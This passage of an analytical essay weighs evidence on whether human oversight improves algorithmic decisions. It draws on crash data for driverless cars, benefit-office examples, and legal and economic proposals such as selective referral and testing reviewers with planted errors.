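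The Tesla comparison fails in several ways. Teslas were newer and more expensive than the average car, and Woods concedes in a footnote that a fair test would use other new cars of similar value. Drivers used the system mostly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile than in cities, and they could switch it off when the road became difficult. The comparison is also unfair to Tesla in one way, because the national figure appears to count crashes, while Tesla counts its own cars involved in crashes. The average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so a typical American vehicle would be in a crash about every 270,000 miles, not every 492,000.

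Most importantly, a person was driving the Tesla with the system's help, so the figure describes a human and a machine together and is not evidence for removing the human. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026) reports that Tesla still makes such claims for its newer software and that senators asked for proof in June 2026.

The IIHS study is the most independent of the three. Companies must report even trivial bumps, so the researchers read each report and judged whether an ordinary driver would have told the police. Only 22 per cent of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles met that standard. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer such crashes than human drivers in the same places. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports city results ranging from 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix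 to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars had 35 per cent fewer.

Waymo's cars did not drive on freeways during the study period, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out, so the result does not cover freeway driving. The cars also often drove empty, which lowers the number of people a crash can injure. This may make the injury figures look better, but it cannot explain why there were fewer crashes.

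Waymo's own figures depend on more choices by the company. It adjusts for the neighbourhoods its cars drive in, which seems fair, and raises the human rate of injury crashes because people fail to report about a third of them. Without the second adjustment, Waymo would still have about 74 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, down from 82 per cent. Deaths are too rare to compare yet, since human drivers would have had only three or four over that distance at the national rate.

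The comparison group also includes all human drivers, even drunk ones. Waymo says there are no public data on taxi and ride-hailing drivers, who would otherwise carry many of its passengers.

The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road safety offices, reacted much as Woods would. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complained that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' record. The evidence is strong enough to support his complaint for Waymo's present service. In Phoenix, a rule that only humans may drive would be hard to defend on safety grounds.

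Minneapolis, however, proposed putting a human in the car with the software, and none of these figures compares Waymo cars with and without such a monitor. A monitor might prevent some of the stranger mistakes that Jalopnik's *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos* describes, such as blocking emergency vehicles or driving through the middle of a police stop. The monitor might also brake for no reason, take over badly or stop paying attention. Woods reports that some people believe a car shared between human and software is less safe than one driven by either alone, but he presents this only as a possibility. The first premise is plausible for driverless taxis but unproven.

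### Repeated faults and unmeasured harms

Woods himself raises one of the best objections to the charge: a single bad algorithm repeats its mistake across millions of decisions. Human drivers do not all make the same mistake at the same time. Waymo's cars have driven past stopped school buses, even after the company was supposed to have fixed the problem.

Suppose an agency's staff decide 10,000 claims a month and get 5 per cent wrong, while a tool gets 4 per cent wrong. The tool makes 100 fewer errors a month. If a faulty update then raises its error rate to 20 per cent, it makes 1,500 more errors a month than the staff would, enough to cancel a year of the earlier improvement in 24 days.

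The danger is real, but having a person approve each decision protects poorly against it, because each reviewer sees only her own cases. In Allegheny County, screeners compensated for faulty scores in individual cases without discovering the fault. An auditor who checked a few hundred of the agency's decisions each week would notice an error rate of 20 per cent almost at once, and one repair would then correct it everywhere. So the objection supports close monitoring and the power to switch the tool off, both of which a legislature can require without requiring a person to take part in every decision.

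Accuracy figures also leave out some of what people value. Woods observes that a car that never exceeded five miles an hour might have a perfect safety record, but nobody would want it. A ride-hailing driver in Minneapolis told reporters that he helps elderly passengers with their groceries and gets drunk ones home safely. This objection can defeat the first premise in sentencing, because people disagree about what punishment is for, so nobody can show that the algorithm alone does "better". The objection is weaker where the aim is clear, such as avoiding injuries.

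The Minneapolis ordinance was mainly about employment. Council member Robin Wonsley said that it was also, at its root, about protecting workers. Crash rates don't measure that benefit, which is also unrelated to the quality of human judgment. Requiring a monitor in order to provide a job does not give human input too much weight in the decision, even if the monitor never touches the wheel. The council would need to compare the rule with other ways of helping drivers who lose work, such as retraining or direct payments.

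Performance can also change after the tests. In the newsletter *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the analyst Motorhead (2026) calculates from Tesla's reports that city streets rose from 36 to 42 per cent of the miles driven with its software in about a year, while crashes increased faster than miles. The newsletter is partisan, but more city driving can raise the crash rate even if the software stays the same. If the software had one crash per million miles on motorways and four in cities, the reported shift would raise its overall rate by about 9 per cent.

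Human performance also drifts, and agencies seldom measure it. The obvious answer is to keep measuring both human and automated performance. This is getting harder for driverless cars. The IIHS researchers say that reading crash reports one at a time will not be practical as fleets grow.

Much of the evidence also comes from companies with something to sell. Even the independent IIHS study depended on mileage that Waymo discloses voluntarily, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Other companies do not have to disclose comparable mileage, and without it nobody can calculate their crash rates. A legislature should therefore demand the data and discount a vendor's claim that its product no longer needs supervision. It should be equally suspicious of an agency that vouches for its human reviewers, and agencies rarely publish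 figures on them.

The last objection is that better average outcomes do not override a person's rights. Woods rejects any right to have a human perform a task, and he would sometimes allow machines that are worse than people if they will soon be better. In his example, self-driving cars that are 20 per cent worse than human drivers go on the road because wide use will improve them. Suppose these cars cause 120 crashes a year for two years, where human drivers would have caused 100, and then 50 a year. The improvement makes up for the 40 extra crashes within ten months. But the people hurt in the first two years are not the ones who benefit later, and they never agreed to the exchange. The forecast of improvement would also probably come from the manufacturer.

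The objection is strong against that proposal and much weaker against a machine that is already safer for everyone. Pedestrians have no obvious right to human drivers if computers would hit fewer of them. Waymo reports 93 per cent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians and 86 per cent fewer that injure cyclists, so its passengers do not seem to be benefiting by putting other people at greater risk. A defendant who claims a right to a human judge has a better case, since he objects to being judged by a machine and not just to the results. If he has that right, a lower average error rate does not remove it. His choice still burdens the rest of the public, as Woods says of litigants who prefer slower and less reliable human justice.

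### What the requirement costs

Supporters of human review seldom have to account for the errors, staff time and delays it can add. Suppose a benefit office uses a tool that gets 600 of 10,000 monthly claims wrong, and the law requires a person to approve every decision. The reviewers correct 240 of the tool's errors but reverse 282 of its 9,400 correct decisions, so the office now makes 642 errors. At 15 minutes a claim, they need 2,500 hours a month, the work of about 17 full-time staff. If each claim waits ten days for a reviewer, claimants wait a total of 100,000 extra days a month, even though the tool had already decided most of their claims correctly.

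The office has also become less consistent. If one reviewer reverses 1 per cent of correct decisions and a colleague reverses 5 per cent, two people with identical claims face very different risks depending on who reviews their file. An agency that wants accountability may still think the reviews are worthwhile, but it might get that accountability more cheaply by making a manager answerable for the whole tool.

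A rule can also delay or block a technology. Waymo estimated that its fleet, then driving about 4 million miles a week, was preventing one crash with a serious injury every eight days. If that is right, delaying a fleet of that size by a year would mean about 46 more such crashes. The company's estimate assumes that people would otherwise have made the same journeys in cars with human drivers, but some would have taken a bus or stayed at home.

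The numbers are smaller for a city like Minneapolis. Suppose Waymo ran 200 cars there, each for 16 hours a day and 50,000 miles a year, with one monitor per car paid $16 an hour. The monitors would cost about $19 million a year. At the rate Waymo reports, the fleet would have a crash with a serious injury about once in nine years, so even if the monitors prevented every such crash, they would cost about $170 million per crash prevented. If Waymo did not operate there and human drivers covered the same 10 million miles a year, the city could expect about two more of these crashes each year.

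Those rates come from cities with almost no snow. The cars might do worse in their first Minnesota winters, and a monitor might then prevent more crashes than calculated here.

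## Rules that make the human role depend on evidence

Minneapolis could have tested whether a human monitor makes a driverless car safer before it tried to put one in every car. A fleet of 200 cars would probably have only about 13 crashes a year that people would normally report to the police, too few to compare cars with and without monitors. The city would instead have had to work out from recordings whether each car would have hit something if its monitor hadn't intervened. Legal scholars and economists have proposed several ways to make the human role depend on such tests.

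### Written justification and public approval

Green would replace human oversight of individual decisions with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency that wants to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions would first have to justify it in a written report. He would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition, however well they work. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and whether the algorithm is accurate, fair and open to inspection. The algorithm would have to meet a higher standard when more is at stake.

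| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| Trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, perhaps with some supervision | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if rigorous research shows a benefit |

If people will work with the algorithm, the report must include evidence that they can oversee it and that decisions improve. Developers would first watch lay people use the algorithm in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then test the staff who would use it. After adoption, the agency would monitor its staff, for instance by checking their overrides for racial disparities. Green would presume that human oversight does not work until an agency proves otherwise.

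The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Green's model for local governments is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A city department that wants a surveillance technology must publish a report on the technology's uses, effects and governance, and the City Council discusses the report at an open meeting before voting. State and federal agencies could adapt the procedure they already follow for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal, invite comments and explain how they responded to the comments in the final version.

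The proposal addresses the moral crumple zone, because an agency head who has vouched for a tool and its reviewers cannot easily blame a caseworker when the tool fails. The evidence for the proposal is indirect. Experiments show that oversight often fails, but they don't show that agencies choose better tools after writing reports. Public approval also takes time and can lead to bad decisions, as public pressure arguably did in Flint.

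The burden of proof is also uneven, because in three of the four cells people decide alone by default and nobody has to show that they decide well. Woods would call this a double standard, and the objection would be reasonable where the task is mainly prediction. An agency could answer it by reporting its staff's unaided error rate next to the algorithm's.

### Rules for the whole system

Crootof and colleagues recommend that lawmakers first state why a human is involved. They list nine roles, including correcting errors, explaining decisions, slowing a process down and preserving jobs. The role determines the powers the person needs. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who explains it must understand the system but need not be able to overrule it. Lawmakers who prefer not to choose a role can require companies to declare one, and offer lighter scrutiny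 to those that do so convincingly. Under this approach, the Minneapolis council would have had to say how far its monitors were there to prevent crashes and how far to preserve jobs.

The law would then regulate everything that affects how well the person can do the job. American railroad rules already do this for systems that stop trains automatically. Designers must put urgent information in the centre of the operator's view, use no more than seven colours, and tell the operator what the automation has done and why. Companies must also write down what they assume about human performance so they can compare those assumptions with experience. Nuclear regulators instead wrote short regulations and 563 pages of guidance on control rooms and their displays. Makers of certain medical devices must test whether the intended users can operate them.

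Employers and prosecutors can undermine a human reviewer even when a system's designers have supported that reviewer well. Many American states make doctors consult an algorithm before they prescribe opioids. The company behind it insists that its score does not replace a doctor's judgment, but a doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high-risk score may risk prosecution, and so has a strong reason never to use the power to override it.

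Crootof and colleagues present the three industries as successes, although the industries' safety records cannot show how much the rules about people contributed. Such rules are expensive to write and follow, and they accept that the expense may not be worthwhile where mistakes don't kill anyone. In those cases, a legislature could set standards for the algorithm's performance and leave the human out.

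In ECGI's *Regulating for “humans-in-the-loop”*, Talia Gillis, a law professor at Columbia University, makes the narrower proposal that regulators assess the decisions produced by the whole process, including the human's part. Regulators who require a human decision still tend to examine the algorithm as if it acted alone. Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision in high-impact federal cases, but the bias tests it requires cover the algorithm's output.

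Her main reason comes from a mathematical model she developed with Jann Spiess and Bryce McLaughlin. In the model, removing a protected characteristic such as sex from an algorithm can increase disparities if its user is biased. Suppose a manager wrongly believes that women leave jobs sooner than men. If the hiring tool takes sex into account and finds no difference, the manager may accept its estimates. If the tool ignores sex, the manager may think it has missed a real difference and mark down every woman. A regulator who tested only the tool would probably prefer the version that ignores sex.

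In Green and Chen's experiment, the same warning raised people's estimates more for black defendants than for white ones, which is evidence that the problem is real. The drawback of Gillis's approach is that each test covers only one group of staff. A vendor can test an algorithm once for all its customers, but an employer has to repeat the test of the combined decision when its staff or the tool changes.

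### Passing a test before relying on a reviewer

Walter (2023), in *Human Oversight Done Right*, proposed adding a test of human oversight to the EU's AI Act while it was still a draft. Before a high-risk system went on the market, its conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, would have to compare outcomes with and without human oversight. If the overseers failed to prevent harm or added to it, the Act would limit or forbid their involvement. The final Act contains duties on design and staffing, but no such test.

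Green rejects simply leaving algorithms to run by themselves, so Walter is not quite right to describe him as wanting to abandon human oversight altogether. They differ more over what should happen when oversight fails a test. Suppose staff alone make 120 errors in 1,000 cases, the tool alone makes 100, and the two together make 110. The reviewers are adding errors, so Walter would reduce their role. Green would not let the agency use the tool with those reviewers. The agency would have to go back to staff alone, who make 120 errors, unless the decision needed so little discretion that Green would allow automation. An agency therefore has to measure all three arrangements to know which remedy is better.

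The conformity assessment may also be the wrong place for the test. The developer usually carries out the assessment and can recruit careful volunteers with plenty of time, whereas its customers' staff may have two minutes a case. A law could require the developer to test whether oversight is feasible and the customer to test whether it works locally, but the two would repeat much of the same work.

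People can still watch the system after a failed test. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes people who intervene in single cases from those who monitor performance over weeks and those who enforce legal obligations. An agency could drop the first group and keep the other two.

### Selective referral

These proposals mostly treat a kind of decision as a unit, but people may improve some cases and worsen others. Under selective referral, the algorithm decides the clear cases and a person decides those where people have proved better. A benefit office could set this up as follows:

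1. It draws 1,000 past claims at random and investigates them thoroughly to find out who was eligible.
2. It groups the claims by the tool's estimate of the chance that the claimant is eligible.
3. Caseworkers decide the same claims as an exercise, with no effect on the claimants.
4. It compares the tool's errors with the caseworkers' in each group, and in future refers only the groups in which the caseworkers do better.

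| Tool's estimate of eligibility | Claims | Tool's errors | Caseworkers' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% or above 90% | 600 | 24 | 48 |
| 10–30% or 70–90% | 250 | 50 | 55 |
| 30–70% | 150 | 60 | 39 |
| All claims | 1,000 | 134 | 142 |

Here the caseworkers are slightly worse than the tool overall, so the office might stop using them if it compared only the overall results. If the office refers only the 150 uncertain claims to the caseworkers, the errors fall to 113 (24 + 50 + 39), and the caseworkers have 85 per cent fewer claims to decide. The office should check this result on new claims, because small differences between groups could be due to chance.

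*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) gives the rule a general form. Suppose an AI system assigns a statement probability *x* of being true, and its probabilities are reliable on average. If the office follows the system, it is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Let *V*(*x*) be the share of such cases that people get right when they see *x*. A person should decide only if *V*(*x*) exceeds the system's probability of being right. At *x* = 0.95, the system is right 95 per cent of the time, so people who are right 90 per cent of the time should leave the case to it. At *x* = 0.55, people who are right 70 per cent of the time should decide the case themselves.

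They tested this with online participants who judged whether statements were true, helped by a system based on GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. In the first round they measured *V*(*x*) and used it to calculate how accurate various arrangements would be. They then registered a plan, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), to test five arrangements with 2,000 participants, each judging eight statements under each arrangement. For all five, the calculated accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy.

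In the best arrangement, the system decided the cases in which it was confident, and people decided the rest with its estimate in front of them. Leaving out the estimate made no detectable difference, presumably because an estimate of about 50 per cent is not very informative. When participants had to decide every case, however, they did significantly better if they saw the estimate, and a three-level signal, like a traffic light, worked about as well as the exact figure. A legal requirement for a human decision therefore changes which design is best.

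Participants put in less effort when the system's confidence seemed high. Some earlier research had suggested withholding precise estimates for this reason, but in this study the drop in effort was too small to outweigh the benefit of the information.

In their August 2026 version, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, the best design would still send people a substantial share of the statements, though far fewer than before. This design would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. They calculated these results from the original participants' answers without running a new experiment. Fact-checking by lay people is also a poor guide to jobs in which staff can telephone a claimant. Agarwal and colleagues used similar logic to calculate a division of chest X-rays for professional radiologists, but no hospital tried it in that study.

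The main danger of selective referral is that the tool will make errors with high confidence, so nobody reviews them. In the benefit office, 24 of the tool's errors are among its high-confidence claims, which no caseworker would see. Some of these errors may involve an unusual fact that the tool doesn't take into account. The office could let claimants ask for a review and also send caseworkers a random one in twenty of the 850 automated claims. The random sample would add about 43 claims to the caseworkers' 150 and show whether the tool was still accurate on high-confidence claims.

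The law can also be an obstacle to referring only the unclear cases to a person, since the clear ones become solely automated decisions. In Britain the ICO, the data protection regulator, gives the example of a hiring manager who considers a successful candidate's whole profile but rejects another with a click because of a low score. Rejecting someone this way does not count as meaningful involvement, so an employer who refers cases selectively must apply the safeguards for automated decisions to the rest. In the EU, an employer would first have to qualify for one of the exceptions in Article 22.

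### Algorithms built to take over part of a job

The person can also choose which cases to refer to the machine. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) study someone who either decides herself or hands the decision to a machine without reviewing its choice. She cannot see everything that matters in a case, so she sorts cases into broad categories and hands over the categories where she expects the machine to do better.

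One of their examples is an AI agent that books flights. Suppose a traveller takes 50 business trips and 50 personal ones, and books 90 per cent of the business trips well but only 60 per cent of the personal ones.

| | Business trips | Personal trips | Agent alone | Traveller and agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General agent | 80% | 80% | 80 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Specialised agent | 50% | 88% | 69 of 100 | 89 of 100 |

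She books business trips herself with either agent, so the general agent's skill at booking them goes unused. The specialised agent is less accurate on its own but gets better results with her, so a regulator or buyer who compared only the agents' own accuracy would pick the wrong one.

Finding the best agent is hard because the designer has to work out which set of categories to serve, and 20 categories already allow more than a million sets. Greenwood and colleagues prove that no quick method is likely to solve every case. In their simulations, which had no human participants, a designer who repeatedly retrained the agent for the categories that users handed over often got good results, though not always the best ones. A specialised agent would also be risky if a user misjudged its limits and let it book business trips outside those limits.

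Designers could apply the same idea to tools that only advise. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, Alex Moehring suggested that developers train AI systems to focus on information the human is not already using, which would leave less evidence for the human to count twice.

### Making the review itself better

Many laws will still require a person in every case, so agencies can only try to improve the review. One way is to make reviewers record a judgment before they see the tool's output. This helped slightly in Green and Chen's experiment, but in the 2025 trial with 70 clinicians, those who recorded a judgment first were no more accurate than those who saw the AI's assessment first. It also makes reviewers do the whole job themselves, which removes most of the time saved by the tool.

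Explanations are popular, but they do not always improve people's decisions. Walter reports a 2022 online experiment he ran with two colleagues on advice from a biased algorithm. A simple explanation of the algorithm helped more participants notice the bias, but their decisions were no better on average. A person can know that advice is bad without knowing the right answer. In the 2026 experiment on radiology cases, the form of a language model's explanation affected doctors' accuracy, so an agency should test the explanation it plans to use.

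Feedback on past decisions worked better in Walter's experiment, because it helped participants notice the bias and decide well. He expects it to work mainly where the algorithm, the task and the staff stay the same. But Green and Chen's participants got worse when they saw the outcome after every case. The two results may be compatible if people overreact to single outcomes but learn something useful about their own reliability.

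Studies that Green cites find that training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it. Training also has to address the mistakes that staff actually make. The fact-checkers responded to the AI's estimates about as strongly as they should have, but were too sure of their own impressions. At least 7.7 per cent of their wrong answers came from errors in combining the evidence. A course on the AI's accuracy would not have addressed their overconfidence, and showing them their own error rates might have helped more. The radiologists underused the AI's evidence but also double-counted it, so training that corrected only the underuse could make their decisions worse. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) likewise finds in theory that trusting an AI system too little can sometimes be protective.

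An agency can test its reviewers' attention by planting errors. The ICO's *Human review* calls this "mystery shopping" and suggests giving reviewers deliberately misleading information to make sure that their input is meaningful. Suppose an office plants 50 wrong decisions among 200 known to be right, and a reviewer reverses 30 of the wrong ones (60 per cent) and 10 of the right ones (5 per cent). She is then 12 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. To reduce errors, that figure must exceed the tool's ratio of right to wrong decisions, which is 9 if the tool is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and 19 if it is wrong in 5 per cent. Her reviews would therefore reduce errors in the first case but not in the second.

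The office must intercept the planted errors before they affect anyone. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, since someone who invents an error knows what makes it wrong. Planting them might keep reviewers alert as well as measure their alertness, but the office would have to compare reviewers with and without planted errors to find out. If it plants too many, reviewers may start to expect errors and reverse more correct decisions.

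Reviewers also need a manageable job. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier concentrating on borderline marks or on the AI's known weaknesses. Faas and colleagues used their comments to write twelve recommendations for designing review software, including that reviewers should understand their role and be able to consult each other. The workshops show what reviewers want, but they don't show whether the recommendations help reviewers catch more errors.

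Written reasons, like those the benefit office used to sort good overrides from bad, require little work. But if staff have to write a paragraph to disagree and nothing to agree, some will agree to save time. Requiring a short reason for every decision avoids this but adds more work. Green lists written justifications and a supervisor's approval among the measures researchers still need to evaluate. Allegheny County's screeners often closed "mandatory" cases even though doing so required a supervisor's approval, so an extra step evidently doesn't always discourage disagreement.

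The reasons are most useful when the agency also scores the overrides. Collins (2018), in *People should use their judgment … except they're often lousy at it*, quotes Andrew McAfee and Erik Brynjolfsson, who study technology and business, advising companies to "keep score" of human and algorithmic decisions over time. If overrides do no better than the algorithm, the first step is to tell people their true success rate. Their evidence includes a study by the sociologist Chris Snijders, who built a model to predict how computer equipment purchases would turn out. Managers with the model's help usually did better than managers without it but worse than the model alone.

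### Decisions that nobody can score

If a court jails a defendant before trial, it cannot find out whether he would have returned to court if released, and people disagree about what makes a sentence right. Crootof and colleagues raise a similar difficulty for any law that uses human reviewers to protect fundamental rights. They ask how a regulator would measure the effect on dignity, and why one reviewer's idea of fairness should decide the outcome. These are good reasons not to rely on error rates alone, but a court or agency can still measure a good deal.

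An agency can start by testing whether its reviewers are consistent. Suppose it gives the same yes-or-no files to two reviewers separately and they disagree on 20 per cent of them. If each file has a right answer, one reviewer must be wrong whenever they disagree, so their average error rate is at least 10 per cent, even if the agency never learns the right answers. If the files have no right answer, the test still shows how often a decision depends on which reviewer gets the file. Agreement proves much less about accuracy, because two reviewers can share a prejudice and an algorithm can make the same mistake every time.

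Reversals on appeal are another measure, but people with money and knowledge appeal more often. An agency can avoid this bias by having a panel rehear a random sample of cases. Suppose the panel rehears 200 overrides and 200 decisions that followed the tool, without knowing which are which, and would reverse 30 per cent of the overrides and 10 per cent of the others. The agency should then examine the overrides, although the panel may share some of the reviewers' habits. The agency can also compare override rates for people of different races with similar files.

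Even a contested decision usually rests partly on checkable facts. Judges may disagree about how much a previous conviction should matter, but not about whether the file lists a conviction that belongs to somebody else. A court could plant that kind of error in an exercise without taking a position on punishment.

If the purpose of review is accountability or a fair hearing, the agency can check for those directly. It can ask reviewers to explain a sample of their decisions, record how long reviewers spend on each file, and ask claimants whether anyone listened to them. The Amsterdam judges in the Uber case relied on evidence like this when they noted that nobody had spoken to the drivers.

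A court cannot use any of these measures to determine whether three years is a better sentence than two. Green would leave such decisions to people unless research showed that the algorithm helped. The court could still find out whether its judges give the same defendant two years on one day and three on another.
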